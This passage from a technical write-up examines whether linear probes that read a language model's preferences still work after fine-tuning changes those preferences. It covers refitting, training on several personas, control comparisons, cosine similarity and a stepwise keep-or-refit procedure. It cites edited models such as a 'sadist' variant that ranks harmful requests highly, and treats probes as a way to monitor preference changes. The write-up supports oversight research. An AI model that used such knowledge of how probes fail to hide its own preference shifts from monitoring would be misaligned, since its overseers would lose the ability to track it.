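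Fewer labels are enough if the researcher already knows which directions might matter. After the edit along another axis, the activations are (2, −3) for the kayak, (1, 0) for the mug, (−1, 3) for the horse and (−2, 0) for the legal documents. The mug's new utility of 1 fixes the first weight at 1, and the kayak's new utility of −1 then fixes the second weight at 1. With these two labels, the probe correctly predicts the other two utilities, 2 for the horse and −2 for the documents. In a real model, the candidate directions could be the first few probes that Gilg and colleagues obtained by removing one direction at a time, since the second probe followed prompted personas almost as well as the first.

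Direct evidence for refitting is poor. Duan included it in a sequence of repairs, but the label-free map always succeeded first, so the experiment doesn't show how well refitting on a few labels would have worked. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained probes on one multiple-choice benchmark and applied them to another. Tuning the DeepSeek-R1 probe on 19 questions from the new benchmark raised its accuracy from 67.77% to 67.78%. However, that experiment kept the same model, and 19 labels may be too few.

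### Fitting one probe on several preference states

The remaining alternative is to prepare for preference changes in advance by training the probe on data from several personas with conflicting preferences. A probe trained on only one set of preferences can predict the utilities well from the content of the options. With several personas, the same kind of task has a high utility in some examples and a low one in others, so content alone predicts the utilities badly and the fit has to rely more on whatever changes in the activations when the preferences change.

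Gilg and colleagues trained probes on Gemma, keeping the training set at 2,000 tasks while varying the number of personas it came from. They tested each probe on a persona it had not been trained on. The mean correlation rose from 0.49 with one training persona to 0.71 with four, which raised the share of variation explained from 24% to 50%.

Averaging could account for part of the gain. Suppose that any two personas' utilities correlate at ρ. The average utilities of k personas then correlate with those of a further persona at

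ρ√k / √(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With ρ at 0.2, this gives 0.20 for one persona and 0.32 for four. So a probe that returned only the average preferences of its training personas would also do better with four of them, even if it didn't respond to the new persona. The paper gives no such baseline for this experiment. But the observed rise of 0.22 is larger than the 0.12 in this example, and 0.71 is far above 0.32, so averaging probably doesn't explain the whole result.

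All of these personas came from prompts, so the result doesn't show that a probe trained this way would still work after the weights change. Researchers could test this directly by training one probe on several of the fine-tuned Llama characters and applying it to another, such as the misalignment variant.

The table compares the repairs with a full refit.

| Repair | New forced choices | What it can mend |
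|---|---|---|
| Correct the offset and scale | None | A common shift or stretch of all readings |
| Map new activations onto old ones | None | General drift, but it also tends to remove the edit |
| Correct the old weights | Perhaps dozens to hundreds of options | A moderate change of direction, or a new mix of known directions |
| Train on several preference states | None after the edit, but several sets before it | Changes like those in the training data |
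| Refit completely | A full set | Any change that leaves the new utilities linearly readable |

### What a refitted probe's success shows

A refitted probe that predicts the new utilities of held-out options is useful, but it provides little evidence about what the edit did inside the model. The edit trained the model to give certain answers, and the researcher computed utilities from those answers and fitted the probe to predict them. A probe might have predicted the new utilities just as well from the original activations, which already distinguish, for example, maths from fiction.

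The refitted probe should be compared with a probe trained on the original model's activations to predict the edited model's utilities. Both should use the same options, division into training and test sets, and search over layers. If the probe on the original model does as well, the new utilities were already readable from the content of the options, and the refitted probe's success is no evidence that the edit changed anything beyond the model's answers.

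A better score for the refitted probe would show that the new utilities are easier to extract from the edited activations. The gain might not be specific to preferences, because further training can make many properties easier to extract. Tsatsos found that harmfulness probes trained on each of eight fine-tuned models scored higher than the base model's probe did on the base model. A fourth probe, trained on the edited activations to predict the old utilities, would help show whether the gain is specific to the new utilities. If the old utilities became easier to extract by a similar amount, the gain is probably general.

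For the Qwen sadist, the four newly trained probes would form this table. The activations are those at layer 38.

| Activations | Trained to predict the original utilities | Trained to predict the sadist's utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen | 0.94 | Not reported |
| Sadist | Not reported | 0.71 |

The missing figure at the top right is the control. Gilg and colleagues already have the activations and utilities for 1,207 tasks, so they could compute it without running either model again. It could well be high, since the sadist ranks harmful requests near the top and maths near the bottom, and the original activations surely distinguish the two. With that many tasks, a difference of less than about 0.04 between the control and the refitted probe could be due to chance.

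None of the studies discussed here ran this control for a preference edit, but the forum post's experiment with pretrained Gemma has the same form if we treat assistant training as the edit. The pretrained model's activations already predicted the assistant's utilities at 0.63, so much of the information was available before assistant training.

*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) makes a related comparison with evaluators' preferences between answers. Probes could already predict these preferences from pretrained models, and training Qwen 3 0.6B on preferences raised the probes' accuracy at most layers. The labels came from evaluators and stayed the same, so the study shows only that a probe can predict preferences from a model not yet trained to follow them.

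### Comparing the old and refitted probes

The cosine similarity between the weights of the old and refitted probes is hard to interpret. The persona probes had a mean cosine of only 0.09 and still transferred to one another's personas, so a low cosine doesn't show that the old probe has failed.

Gilg and colleagues got cosines of 0.71 to 0.96 between probes on the unedited Gemma just by leaving out one source of tasks, so a moderately high cosine after an edit, such as 0.75, doesn't show that the edit changed anything.

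Tsatsos compared the base models' harmfulness probes with new ones trained on the distilled models. The cosine similarities between the old and new probes were between 0.67 and 0.77, although the old probes' AUCs on the distilled models were at most 0.033 lower than the new ones'. Two regularised probes can differ even if the underlying directions agree, so Tsatsos treats these cosines as lower bounds on agreement. Reports of such a cosine should also include the cosine between two probes fitted to separate halves of the data from the same model. Any rescaling of the activations must be undone before computing a cosine, so that both probes' weights are in the same units.

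The probes' predictions are more informative. The researcher applies both probes to the edited model's activations for the same held-out options and compares each set of predictions with the new utilities. An overall correlation can still mislead if the edit changed only a small share of the options. Suppose the utilities average zero and the edit flips the sign of a random tenth of them. If the old probe still predicted the old utilities perfectly and the refitted probe predicted the new ones perfectly, their predictions would correlate at 0.80, even though they would be opposite for every option the edit changed.

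The comparison should therefore focus on the options whose utility changed most. As with reversed pairs, some of these changes will be noise, so the researcher should use one set of choices to select the options and another to score the probes. The comparison should also include the control probe, which shows how well the original activations predict the new utilities of the same options.

### Deciding whether to keep or refit

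Most of the work of a full refit can wait until a small sample shows whether it is necessary. The sample sizes and cut-offs below are suggestions, since no study has tested them on utility probes.

1. **Check the probe on the original model.** Compute its correlation with the old utilities on held-out options, and again on left-out topics. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), which uses probes to measure a model's beliefs, follows this order. The researchers kept a layer's probe only if it reached an AUC of at least 0.95 on its training data, and they checked that the probes generalised before applying them to fine-tuned models. A probe that fails here isn't worth testing on the edited model.

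2. **Measure how much the preferences changed.** Draw 200 options at random from those the probe was not trained on, and fit new utilities to the edited model's choices between them. At 15 comparisons per option, this takes 1,500 choices, or 3,000 with a repeat measurement. Compute the correlation between the old and new utilities and divide it by the square root of the product of their reliabilities (the correlations between repeat measurements). A result near 1 means that there was little change for the probe to follow, though its direction may still have drifted.

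3. **Score the old probe.** Correlate its readings on the new activations with the new utilities, and divide by its held-out correlation from step 1. One could require a ratio of at least 0.9. Duan fixed the criteria for failure before the main experiment, which is a good precaution here too. The Qwen sadist would fail clearly, with a ratio of −0.10 to 0.94, or about −0.11. If the probe fails, go to step 5.

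4. **Test it on what changed.** Take the 50 options whose utility changed most, and correlate the change in each option's reading with the change in its utility. A worthless probe has a 5% chance of a correlation beyond ±0.28 on 50 options, so the result should be well above that. If it is, keep the probe and correct its offset and scale if anyone uses the absolute readings. If step 2 showed hardly any change, skip this test, because the differences would be mostly noise.

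5. **Try correcting the old weights.** Fit the correction on 160 of the 200 options and predict the other 40, then rotate until each option has been in the test group once. Compute the ratio from step 3 again with these predictions. If it passes, check the corrected probe on a new sample before using it, and include options that changed a lot.

6. **Refit completely and run the control.** Compute the refitted probe's held-out correlation and subtract that of a probe trained on the original activations to predict the new utilities. If the refitted probe itself does badly, check the reliability of the new utilities first, then try other layers and tokens.

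If the difference in step 6 is close to zero, the refitted probe can still estimate the current model's utilities for new options. But it may depend only on the content of those options, in which case it would return the same utilities after the next edit. It should not be used to monitor later changes unless it passes steps 3 and 4 on a model whose preferences have changed again.
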